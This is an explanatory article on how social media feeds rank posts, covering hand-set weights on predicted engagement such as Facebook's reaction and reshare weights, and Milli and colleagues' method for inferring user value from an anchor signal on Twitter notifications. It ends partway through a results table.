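# Inferred User Value and Hand-Set Weights in Recommender Systems: Interpretability and Control

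## How a feed turns predicted behaviour into a ranking

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a collection too large to look through and ranks them. Amazon deployed the first widely known one, for products, in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed with one for films in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s. Recommender systems now order the posts on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, and choose nearly everything people watch on TikTok.

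The alternative is to show the newest posts first, which works badly when there are many posts. By 2016, just before Instagram began ranking its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in it, according to a company figure cited in Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Ranking also keeps people on the app. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by platform staff and academics.

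Most large feeds rank items by what the user will probably do with them. The industry uses "engagement" to mean actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and watching. "Behaviour" also includes muting, blocking and reporting, which Cunningham and colleagues classify separately as user controls.

### One request, start to finish

X (2026) documents how its For You feed handles a request. When a user opens the app, the system fetches their recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two sources. The first is a store of recent posts by followed accounts. The second is the rest of X, where one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates,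 old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

The next step is scoring. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, uses the user's history to estimate the probability that they will take each of fifteen actions on each surviving candidate post. Eleven of the actions are broadly positive, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post and following its author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. X built the network so that it cannot compare candidates with one another, so a post's predictions don't depend on the other posts in the batch.

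A formula then combines the fifteen predictions into one number, the ranking score. The system lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the list and keeps the highest-scoring posts. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore before the user sees the feed.

Other companies follow much the same order. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves candidates, predicts the likelihood of each action, combines the predictions "via weights in an objective function" and then applies some business rules. It has a few hundred milliseconds to do this for hundreds of posts. The retrieval step is needed because running a large model over billions of posts each time someone opens the feed would take too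 long, so a process that needs less computation first cuts them to a few hundred. Instagram repeats the scoring at several stages of narrowing, each with its own formula, and the late stage also handles a few hundred candidates, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### The weighted sum

The usual combining formula is very simple. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the predicted behaviours, and give each one a weight, w₁, w₂ and so on. The ranking score is

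score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where k is the number of behaviours. A weight can be negative. On X the weights for blocking, muting and reporting are, so a post that the user will probably report sinks.

The best-known example comes from TikTok. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind* (2021), reported for the New York Times on a leaked internal document that explained the app's algorithm to less technical employees. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine, and Gizmodo printed its equation, which in slightly tidier notation runs:

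score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the symbols. In *What Makes TikTok Tick*, DeepLearning.AI, an education company, took P to be a predicted probability, E an estimated amount, and V how much TikTok values the action. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) write w, for weight, where the document has V, and that is surely the right reading. V can be confusing because it stands for what an action is worth to the company's ranking, which need not be what the video is worth to the person watching it. The term "value model", which engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, use for the whole weighted sum, can cause the same confusion.

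TikTok's staff warned in the document that the equation was highly simplified and that the real one was much more complicated but followed the same logic. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times, called the design "traditional stuff", as quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He attributed the company's advantage to machine learning, huge volumes of data and very engaged users. Pixel Envy relays a report by Zeyi Yang of the news site Protocol that the same formula, word for word, had already been circulating for months in a Chinese document apparently about Douyin, TikTok's Chinese version.

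The weights matter a good deal, as an invented example shows. Two posts compete for the top of one user's feed. Post A is a jab at a local politician, and Post B shows how to mend a bicycle puncture. The platform predicts likes, shares and replies. It gives a like a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 4, but it has not yet set the weight for a reply.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
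|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (politician) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Post B (puncture) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The post about the puncture ranks first when the reply weight is 1, but the post about the politician (Post A) ranks first when it is 5, even though the posts, the user and every prediction about the user are the same in both columns. The order flips at a weight of 2.2, which is Post A's deficit of 0.11 on likes and shares together divided by its lead of 0.05 on the probability of a reply. Multiplying all three weights by ten would not change the order, because only the ratios between them matter. Real changes can be far larger than the one in the table. Facebook once weighted a reshare at 30 times a like, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5, as Narayanan recounts from leaked documents.

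A platform's weights do not directly show what it cares about, because the predictions they multiply differ in scale. Playtime comes in seconds and likes come as probabilities. Twenty expected seconds at a weight of 0.01 add 0.2 to the score, four times what a 5% chance of a like adds at a weight of 1. If almost nobody ever reports a post, the weight on reporting has to be very large to affect the ranking. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* covers X's release of its weights in August 2026. Even those weights mean little without some idea of how large the predictions usually are.

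Production formulas are also more complicated than a plain sum, though they still turn a set of separate predictions into one number. Cunningham and colleagues write that the core is typically a linear combination of predictions, but that the full algorithm often has hundreds of further terms, or weights that change with context. Instagram multiplies some groups of terms together. Facebook adjusted its sum according to how close the user was to the person posting.

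### Two places where a system can learn

A platform can use machine learning to predict what the user will do, to decide how to combine those predictions into a ranking, or to do both. The two tasks are easy to confuse because they are adjacent parts of the same system.

Facebook came to predict users' behaviour with machine learning but kept setting weights by hand. In 2010 it ranked posts with EdgeRank, a formula written entirely by engineers. EdgeRank multiplied a score for the user's closeness to the poster by a weight for the type of item (photos counted more than text, for instance) and favoured newer posts. By 2018, when Facebook introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions", a trained model was estimating how likely each user was to like, comment on or reshare each post, while employees still set by hand how much each action counted.

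That division of labour is now normal, and the prediction models have become very sophisticated. LinkedIn's newest model takes the last 1,000 posts in a member's training history, pairs each with the member's response, and learns to predict the action at every point in the sequence. Hertel and colleagues compared it with the old model in A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a system, and found that members with the new model spent 2.10% more time on the feed. X goes furthest, reporting that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and relies on the transformer to determine relevance from the user's history. But after the transformer makes its predictions, X's system still multiplies each of fifteen probabilities by a weight and adds the results.

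Platforms often keep the rule that combines predictions into a score separate from the models that make the predictions. Twitter (now X) left the weights out of the code it released in 2023. Narayanan explained in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the company changed them too often to keep them with the rest of the code, so it had to publish them separately. Chen and colleagues describe Instagram's sum as "a formula, not a learned function", so engineers can add or remove a term within hours by changing the configuration. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which simulates X from outside the company, makes the same separation. One layer of the simulation predicts replies, retweets, likes and quotes, another combines the four into a score, and only the scoring rule varies between runs.

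Machine learning has taken over the prediction step but not the step that combines predictions into a ranking, largely because predictions can be checked against what users do. If a platform estimates a 6% chance that a user will reply to a post, it can show the post to many similar users, count the replies, and correct the estimate in the next round of training. The combining step has no comparable check, because no log records whether a reply was worth five likes to the person who wrote it. Someone has to decide that value or estimate it from something else, and the dispute between hand-set weights and inferred value is about how to do so.

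### Behaviour and value

The decision is hard because people sometimes act on things they are not glad to have seen. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give three examples: a person may reply to a post because it made them angry, click on it just to find out more, or watch an addictive video out of temptation. The platform records each of these as a success. Value here means how much an item is worth to the user on reflection. Milli, Pierson and Garg contrast it with an immediate, automatic preference, and Narayanan gives an example where the two differ: a TikTok user swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots because the expert, a woman, does not fit the stereotype, then lingers on an angry video, enjoys it and regrets it later.

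A like is better evidence of value than a click, because people click on good and bad items alike but mostly save their likes for things they think well of. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. It then moved to a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but over the longer run more users kept coming back. Likes are imperfect evidence too, because some people like nearly everything. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

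Platforms rely on behaviour anyway because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record on more than half a million videos, far more than anyone would answer survey questions about. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) includes this compromise in its definition of engagement, which says that companies choose these signals as indicators of value, knowing that the two will not always match.

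Companies also want their rankings to improve certain long-run outcomes, called target metrics. The TikTok document lists "user value" first among four goals for the algorithm, but gives the "ultimate goal" as adding daily active users. A target metric is distinct from both behaviour and value, since people return every day to apps they wish they used less.

Designs differ in how they turn behaviour into a score. In the most common one, employees set the weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. In the main alternative, a model infers value as a latent variable (a quantity that can't be observed and must be estimated from its effects), learning from data how likes, replies and clicks relate to it. Milli, Belli and Hardt built such a model at Twitter. A design between the two keeps a formula that people can read but has an algorithm choose its weights. Instagram does this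 by automatically searching for the weights that most improve a few of its target metrics.

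## The case for weights that people set

Companies that train models on billions of interactions still have employees set some weights by hand, such as how many likes a reply is worth. Milli and colleagues, who also derive the best weights from a formal model, give two reasons. Designers can interpret a short list of weights more easily than a trained model, so they can use the weights to shape the platform. Employees may also be better than current models at judging how producers (the people and organisations whose content the recommender ranks) will respond to a change. A model that infers value from past behaviour typically doesn't account for publishers rewriting their headlines to suit the new ranking. Milli and colleagues offer this second reason only as a possibility and do not test it.

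Hand-set weights are simple to change. Suppose a company decides that its feed is too quarrelsome and lowers the weight on replies from 5 to 2. Each post's score falls by three times its predicted chance of a reply, so a post with no predicted chance of a reply keeps its score. The company doesn't have to retrain the prediction models, and an engineer can restore the old weight the same day if the change goes badly.

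People outside engineering can argue about a weight too. A lawyer or a press officer can object that a weight of five is too high without knowing how a transformer works. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a dispute that shows why this helps. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it caused far worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to do. The policymakers answered that it should stop a person from firing back while causing as little serious injury and as little danger to bystanders as possible. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points. The policymakers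 could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. This selected a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

A feed with hand-set weights divides the work the same way, with prediction models in place of the ballistics experts and employees in place of the policymakers.

### How companies arrive at the numbers

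Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed the internal papers. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017. Late that year the company decided to rank posts by how much "meaningful social interaction" (MSI) they would produce, and to measure its own success the same way. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's report for CNN, quotes an internal note in which staff asked how they could use research to set the weights "in a little over one month".

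Facebook staff based the weights on a survey, experiments and their own judgement. The survey asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. The answers depended more on who the other person was than on what that person did. Many people cared little about having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff also used experiments in which Facebook had given some posts slightly more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts people would then write.

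For the first half of 2018, Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text, 15 for an RSVP to an event, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) lists the RSVP at 30 points instead. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the two users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It tested the scale three times on a subset of users before launch.

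This was more research than the phrase "hand-set" suggests, but much of it studied the people who post rather than the readers for whom the feed ranks posts. An experiment on whether extra comments encourage someone to post again measures the comments' effect on the poster, not the post's value to a reader. Jenna Burrell, then director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, made a related criticism to Metz, saying that the note did not mention asking people about the content of the posts. The survey did not determine the weights either. Users placed little value on reshares, yet a reshare with a few words added got the top score.

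Twitter's engineers originally used a simpler rule, choosing weights so that each predicted behaviour would, on average, add a nearly equal amount to the score. They then adjusted the weights from time to time to improve the platform's metrics. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the formula, quotes this account from Twitter's documentation. The rule gives rare actions large weights. In the guide's worked example, a 1% chance that the user will reply and the author will engage with the reply adds 0.75 to a post's score, while a 20% chance of a like adds only 0.10.

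Better prediction models have not ended the practice. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce*, describe the ranker behind product search at the delivery company DoorDash. One neural network predicts whether a shopper will click on an item, add it to the cart and buy it. It also predicts how well the item fits the search, having learned this from labels that a language model produced for more than 100 million pairs of searches and items. The final score is

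score = α × P(click) + β × P(add to cart) + γ × P(purchase) + (1 − α − β − γ) × relevance

and the team tuned α, β and γ through offline tests and several live trials. In a three-week A/B test the new ranker raised the purchase rate by 1.10% and the value of orders by 0.50%.

The DoorDash team also trained a version of the network to predict relevance but left the prediction out of the score. This version ranked items by relevance barely better than a network with no training on relevance (0.823 against 0.812, where 1 is perfect). Relevance improved much more when the team gave the prediction its own weight in the score. The team raised that weight in steps and plotted the gain in relevance against the loss in predicted purchases, which gives a manager a curve from which to choose a trade-off. A modest weight improved relevance a lot with very little loss in predicted purchases.

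Yan and Li (2025), of the personal-finance company Intuit Credit Karma, automate far more in *ReAlign* but still leave the weights to people. Their system scores a whole ordered list instead of one item at a time. A transformer estimates how likely the user is to scroll down to each position, and the clicks, watch time, likes and other outcomes the item there will bring. A second model learns to produce lists that score well. During training, the system learns how heavily to count its errors on each objective. But it adds the objectives together using a "manually specified business importance weight" for each one, which Yan and Li keep separate from the learned weights because it expresses the company's preferences.

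In a companion paper, *SurvEval*, Yan and Li (2025) set all these weights equal for a test on data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, and their method ranked better than four others. The result supports their model of scrolling more than it supports equal weights. Yan and Li leave learning the weights for each user to future work, and Chen, Chi and colleagues do the same for weights that vary by search. Engineers at Pinterest have described the ongoing drawbacks of tuning by hand, but companies with the skill to build these systems evidently still accept those drawbacks.

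### Why rough weights can predict well

Dawes gathered evidence that crude weights often do nearly as well as weights fitted to data, and sometimes better. This evidence is relevant to weights chosen in a month by survey and judgement, which look crude by comparison. Dawes calls a linear model, or weighted sum, "proper" if its weights are fitted to predict a measured outcome as closely as possible, usually by regression, and "improper" if they are chosen by intuition, drawn at random or set equal.

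One of Dawes's examples is a model that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, calls such models "almost laughably simple". The main evidence comes from five systematic comparisons. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

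| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, from 10 measures; Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades; Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students, from 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
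| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses, from 3 features | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, randomised only the size of each weight. They fixed its sign in advance, so that a better exam score always counted in a student's favour, and averaged the results of 10,000 random draws for each example. These models did at least as well as the human judges in every row, and equal weights did better still. Equal weights also predicted better than regression in three of the four rows that allow the comparison.

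Part of the explanation is that regression needs a lot of data. With few cases it fits noise in the sample, and Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases. The other part is what Dawes calls a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions as the best ones. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated signals on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though the weight of Y relative to X is four times as large in the first formula.

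Adding signals also helps in its own right. Suppose there are M signals on a common scale, that they correlate with the outcome at r₁, r₂ and so on, and that they correlate with one another at r̄ on average. Their plain sum then correlates with the outcome at

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

Since r̄ cannot exceed 1, the denominator cannot exceed M, so the sum predicts at least as well as the signals do on average. It predicts much better when the signals are only weakly correlated with one another. For example, if ten signals each correlate with the outcome at 0.3 and with one another at 0.2, their sum correlates with the outcome at 0.57.

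Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. For a feed, this suggests that employees should choose which behaviours count and in which direction, and a formula should combine them. If employees choose well, the exact weights should matter less than people who argue over them assume.

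### How far the result carries over to feeds

A platform can't cite scarce data as a reason to set weights by hand. In the study of psychiatric patients, the largest in the table, there were 78 patients for every test score, and regression predicted clearly better than equal weights. A large feed collects more observations than that in a fraction of a second. If the company wants to predict something it can measure, such as whether users return next month, it has good reason to fit the weights.

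Value is different because nobody can measure it directly, a situation Dawes also discusses. Admissions committees would like to pick students who will achieve "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well and which would take decades to observe. They have good reason to think it is associated with intelligence and past achievement. Since regression has no outcome to fit, Dawes suggests adding up the measures they have. The same reasoning supports hand-set weights on likes and shares, but it has a weakness that better data won't remove. All the correlations in the table come from outcomes that somebody could measure, and no one can compute how well a hand-weighted feed tracks value without first finding a stand-in for value.

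The result also depends on getting the signs right and putting the signals on one scale. Consider again two uncorrelated signals, X and Y, with an ideal score of X + Y. If a designer weights Y five times too heavily, the resulting score still correlates with the ideal at 0.83, and even a thirtyfold error only lowers the correlation to 0.73. But if Y should count against an item, the ideal score is X − Y, and the designer's X + Y has no correlation with it. Large errors in the size of the weights matter more when there are more signals, because one overweighted signal outweighs the others. With fifteen uncorrelated signals that should count equally, a score dominated by one of them correlates with the ideal at only 0.26.

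Feeds also differ from Dawes's examples in that a user sees only the top of the ranking, where extreme scores collect, while a correlation describes the whole range of cases. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation by Merrill and Oremus (2021), reports that the average Facebook post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a harmful post by halving its score, which made no difference to posts with scores that high.

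Retrieval has also already filtered the posts that reach the scoring stage. Dawes notes that the measures tend to correlate negatively among students whom a university has admitted, since a student with weak grades usually got in because of some other strength. Posts that pass retrieval may well show the same pattern, and results are robust to the choice of weights only if the signals don't correlate negatively. In Denver the choice was easy because all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. Comparing a few hundred posts on fifteen behaviours leaves far more contenders, so the result depends more on the weights.

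Finally, the students in these studies had earned their grades before any researcher chose the weights, whereas producers on a platform can see what ranks well and make more of it.

### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking algorithm counted each of them as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like" and signals a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook also tended to set high weights on new features so that people would adopt them, a reason unrelated to value to the user. In public, the company said only that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes".

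Some employees saw the risk right away. One asked on an internal message board whether the change would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, whereas one about a political figure punching another would draw angry emojis and so spread further. A colleague replied that it was possible, but the weights stayed in place. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage* quotes the exchange.

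| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | Love and sad rise to 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. That April the company began demoting posts with disproportionately many angry reactions. In July staff began circulating a proposal to give several types of reaction the same weight as a like, or no weight. Managers rejected it at the last minute because they did not want to rank one emotion above another, and a later attempt that year also failed.

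Further research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it decided to stop counting angry reactions. Afterwards its data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus report the direction of these effects but not their size. Facebook also raised the weights for love and sad reactions and stopped counting one-character comments at about the same time, so the change to the angry weight may not explain all of these effects.

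The fivefold weight could have done harm even though angry reactions were rare overall, because a feed ranks individual posts and angry reactions gathered on particular kinds. A post that drew 200 of them earned as many points as one with 1,000 likes. Reason (2021) pointed out that people clicked "love" about 25 times as often as "angry", 11 billion times a week against 429 million, and concluded that the weight mostly promoted posts that people loved. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* likewise objected that the Post's headline singled out anger when the weight applied to every new emoji. Both are right about the totals, since angry reactions at five points each would have supplied under 2% of the combined points from likes, loves and angers.

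The reaction weights were also only part of the MSI change, and employees traced much of the trouble to the weight on reshares. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive material. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking it or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed had its own interest in complaining, since its traffic fell 13% in the first half of that year, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously. Their surveys that summer had found that many users thought their feeds had got worse.

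Political parties adapted too. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and politicians have other reasons to go negative. Still, they describe the kind of strategic response that Milli and colleagues think people may foresee better than models can. The employee with the coffee example had foreseen which posts would gain, but that didn't change the weight.

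The overhaul achieved some of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz also cite, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful, though the weight on reshares and comments outweighed those benefits.

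In Dawes's terms, Facebook's error with anger was one of sign, and cutting the weight from 5 to 4 still counted anger as approval. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told a user that people could click the angry face to show that they disliked something, but clicking it made Facebook show them more of it. A negative weight would not obviously have been right either. One employee argued that posts that make people angry may be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. The haha reaction has the same problem. Metz reports that people in Myanmar took it as an insult on posts that were not meant to be funny. If a reaction's meaning changes with the user and the post, no single weight for it can be right everywhere.

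The repair was technically trivial but took about three years. Part of the delay came from the wish not to judge emotions, and part came from using MSI both to rank posts and to measure success, which made any cut to a weight that produced interactions look like a loss. In 2020 the team working on harmful content proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down long chains of reshares. Facebook had already done this for political and health posts, and early tests had shown less false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to the head of the team.

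Because the angry weight was a separate number, researchers could point to it, suggest other values and see what happened when it changed. People outside engineering also took part, though not always on behalf of users. Before settling on zero, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Having weights also didn't make the whole system easy to understand. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a post by an employee mourning the loss of an internal tool that explained why a given post ranked where it did.

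Facebook could change a weight quickly when it wanted to. It had weighted live video at up to 600 times the normal level to encourage streaming, and staff had seen low-quality videos spread extremely fast as a result. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, it capped that weight at 60 times the normal level.

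## The case for inferring value from one trusted signal

A platform that wants to rank by value seems to have no measured outcome to fit weights to, and Dawes advised adding up the available signals in that case. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues argue that the platform has more information to use. Twitter's logs include a few actions that leave little doubt about whether a user valued an item. Someone who presses "See less often" on a notification, for example, presumably did not value it. Designers can use such an action as an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value they assume they know, and learn how other behaviours relate to value from how often each occurs together with the anchor. If people almost never press "See less often" on items they retweet, a retweet is good evidence of value.

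In a similar use of anchors in medicine, Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2016), in *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models*, wanted a program that could suggest conditions an emergency doctor might have missed. Labelling thousands of patient records by hand would have cost too much, so experts instead named anchors for each of 23 conditions, such as a medication or a phrase in the notes. The model treated the conditions as hidden and the anchors as fallible evidence of them. The test used billing codes as a stand-in for the true labels. Given all but one of a patient's conditions, the model identified the missing one 68% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that treated every anchor as correct and 71% for one trained on the labels themselves. So where researchers could check the answers, treating anchors as imperfect evidence closed most of the gap between those two models.

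### Value as a hidden variable

Milli and colleagues treat value as a variable V with two states: V = 1 if the user values the item and V = 0 if not. A is the anchor, which equals 1 if the user pressed the button, and B stands for all the other behaviours. The goal is to find

P(V = 1 | A, B)

which is the probability that the user values an item, given everything the user did with it. This probability would replace the weighted sum as the thing to optimise. Because it depends on what the user has already done, a platform would compute it for past items and then train its ranking models to find new items likely to score well.

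A diagram called a Bayesian network shows which behaviours depend on which. An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a "parent" and the second its "child". Twitter users have to click or open a notification before they can reply to the tweet in it, so the diagram has arrows from clicking and opening to replying. It also has arrows from value to almost every behaviour. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the two variables have no direct connection.

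The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. The first is that it carries information about value whatever else the user did. For every combination b of the other behaviours,

P(A = 1 | B = b, V = 1) ≠ P(A = 1 | B = b, V = 0)

Counting button presses would be useless for inferring value if people pressed the button equally often on items they valued and items they didn't. On Twitter the button exists only in the app's notifications tab, so presses provide no direct evidence about notifications the user never saw there. The model has to infer the value of those notifications from the ones users did see in the tab.

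The second assumption is that the anchor has no children, so no other behaviour depends on it. This is plausible because such strong feedback is usually the last thing a user does with an item. If W stands for the anchor's parents other than value, the assumption gives

P(A | V, B) = P(A | V, W)

which makes the problem far smaller. Twitter's network has 14 behaviours besides the anchor, and they could combine in up to 16,384 ways, each with its own press rates. Only three of the 14 are parents of the anchor, and those three can combine in at most eight ways.

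The third assumption is about items on which the user did press the button:

P(V = 1 | A = 1, W) = P(V = 1 | A = 1)

A press means the same thing whether or not the user clicked first. Milli and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that people give such strong feedback only when they are confident. The assumption applies only when the user presses, so clicks can still be evidence about value when the user doesn't.

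### From presses to value

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users never press "See less often" on items they value and press it on 10% of the items they don't. Out of 1,000 items that users clicked, they pressed it on 30. Those 30 are about 10% of the unvalued items, so about 300 of the clicked items were unvalued, and the probability that a user values a clicked item is 0.70. If users press it on only 0.5% of retweeted items, the same arithmetic gives 0.95 for a retweet.

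The general version needs two press rates, r₀ for unvalued items and r₁ for valued ones. Let x₀ be the probability that an item shows some behaviour b and is unvalued, and x₁ the probability that it shows b and is valued. Then

P(b and press) = r₀x₀ + r₁x₁

P(b and no press) = (1 − r₀)x₀ + (1 − r₁)x₁

The logs supply the left-hand sides, so if the press rates are known, there are two equations with two unknowns, x₀ and x₁. Inverting the two-by-two matrix of press rates recovers both. The inverse exists exactly when the determinant, r₀ − r₁, is not zero, which is the first assumption about the anchor.

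Solving the equations gives a short formula. If s is the press rate among items with behaviour b, then

unvalued share = (s − r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)

In the example, this is 0.03 divided by 0.10, or 30%. The model can then account for whether each item got a press. Of the 970 clicked items without a press, 700 were valued, so their probability of value is 0.72, compared with zero for the 30 items with a press.

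Epidemiologists use the same inversion to correct for measurement error. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012), by Judea Pearl, applies it to recover causal effects when researchers can observe a variable only with error. They can sometimes learn the error rates from a validation study, which measures the variable without error in part of the population. Nobody has an error-free measurement of value, so at least some of what determines the press rates has to be assumed.

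The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose that clicking makes people more likely to press, because they have then seen enough to judge, and that they press on 20% of the unvalued items they click. The same 30 presses then imply only 150 unvalued items, and the probability that a clicked item is valued rises from 0.70 to 0.85. The data on clicked items are identical in both cases, so they don't determine which press rate is right.

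### Twitter's notifications

Milli and colleagues tried the method on notifications that Twitter's machine learning system chose to send, such as one saying that an account had just tweeted after a long silence. A user could open such a notification from the phone's home screen or click on it in the notifications tab, and then like, retweet, quote or reply to the tweet, follow a link or watch a video. The system also logged how long the user lingered on the tweet and whether they then stayed active in the app for more than two minutes. Users could opt out of home-screen notifications at any time, and the model attributed an opt-out to any of these notifications the user had seen within the previous day.

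The researchers used "See less often" as the anchor and set the probability that a user valued a notification after pressing it to zero. They also assumed that users valued half of all notifications. They then fitted the model to three days of interactions by millions of users.

They compared three networks. In the simplest, known as naive Bayes, each behaviour depends only on value. The second adds every link the app's design requires, such as the one from opening a notification to replying. The full network also adds links from clicking and opening to "See less often". The table gives the probability of value that each network infers from one behaviour alone.

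| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | Without links from click and open to the anchor | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicking in the tab | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| High active minutes afterwards | 0 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | 0 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Clicking a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
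| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Liking | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

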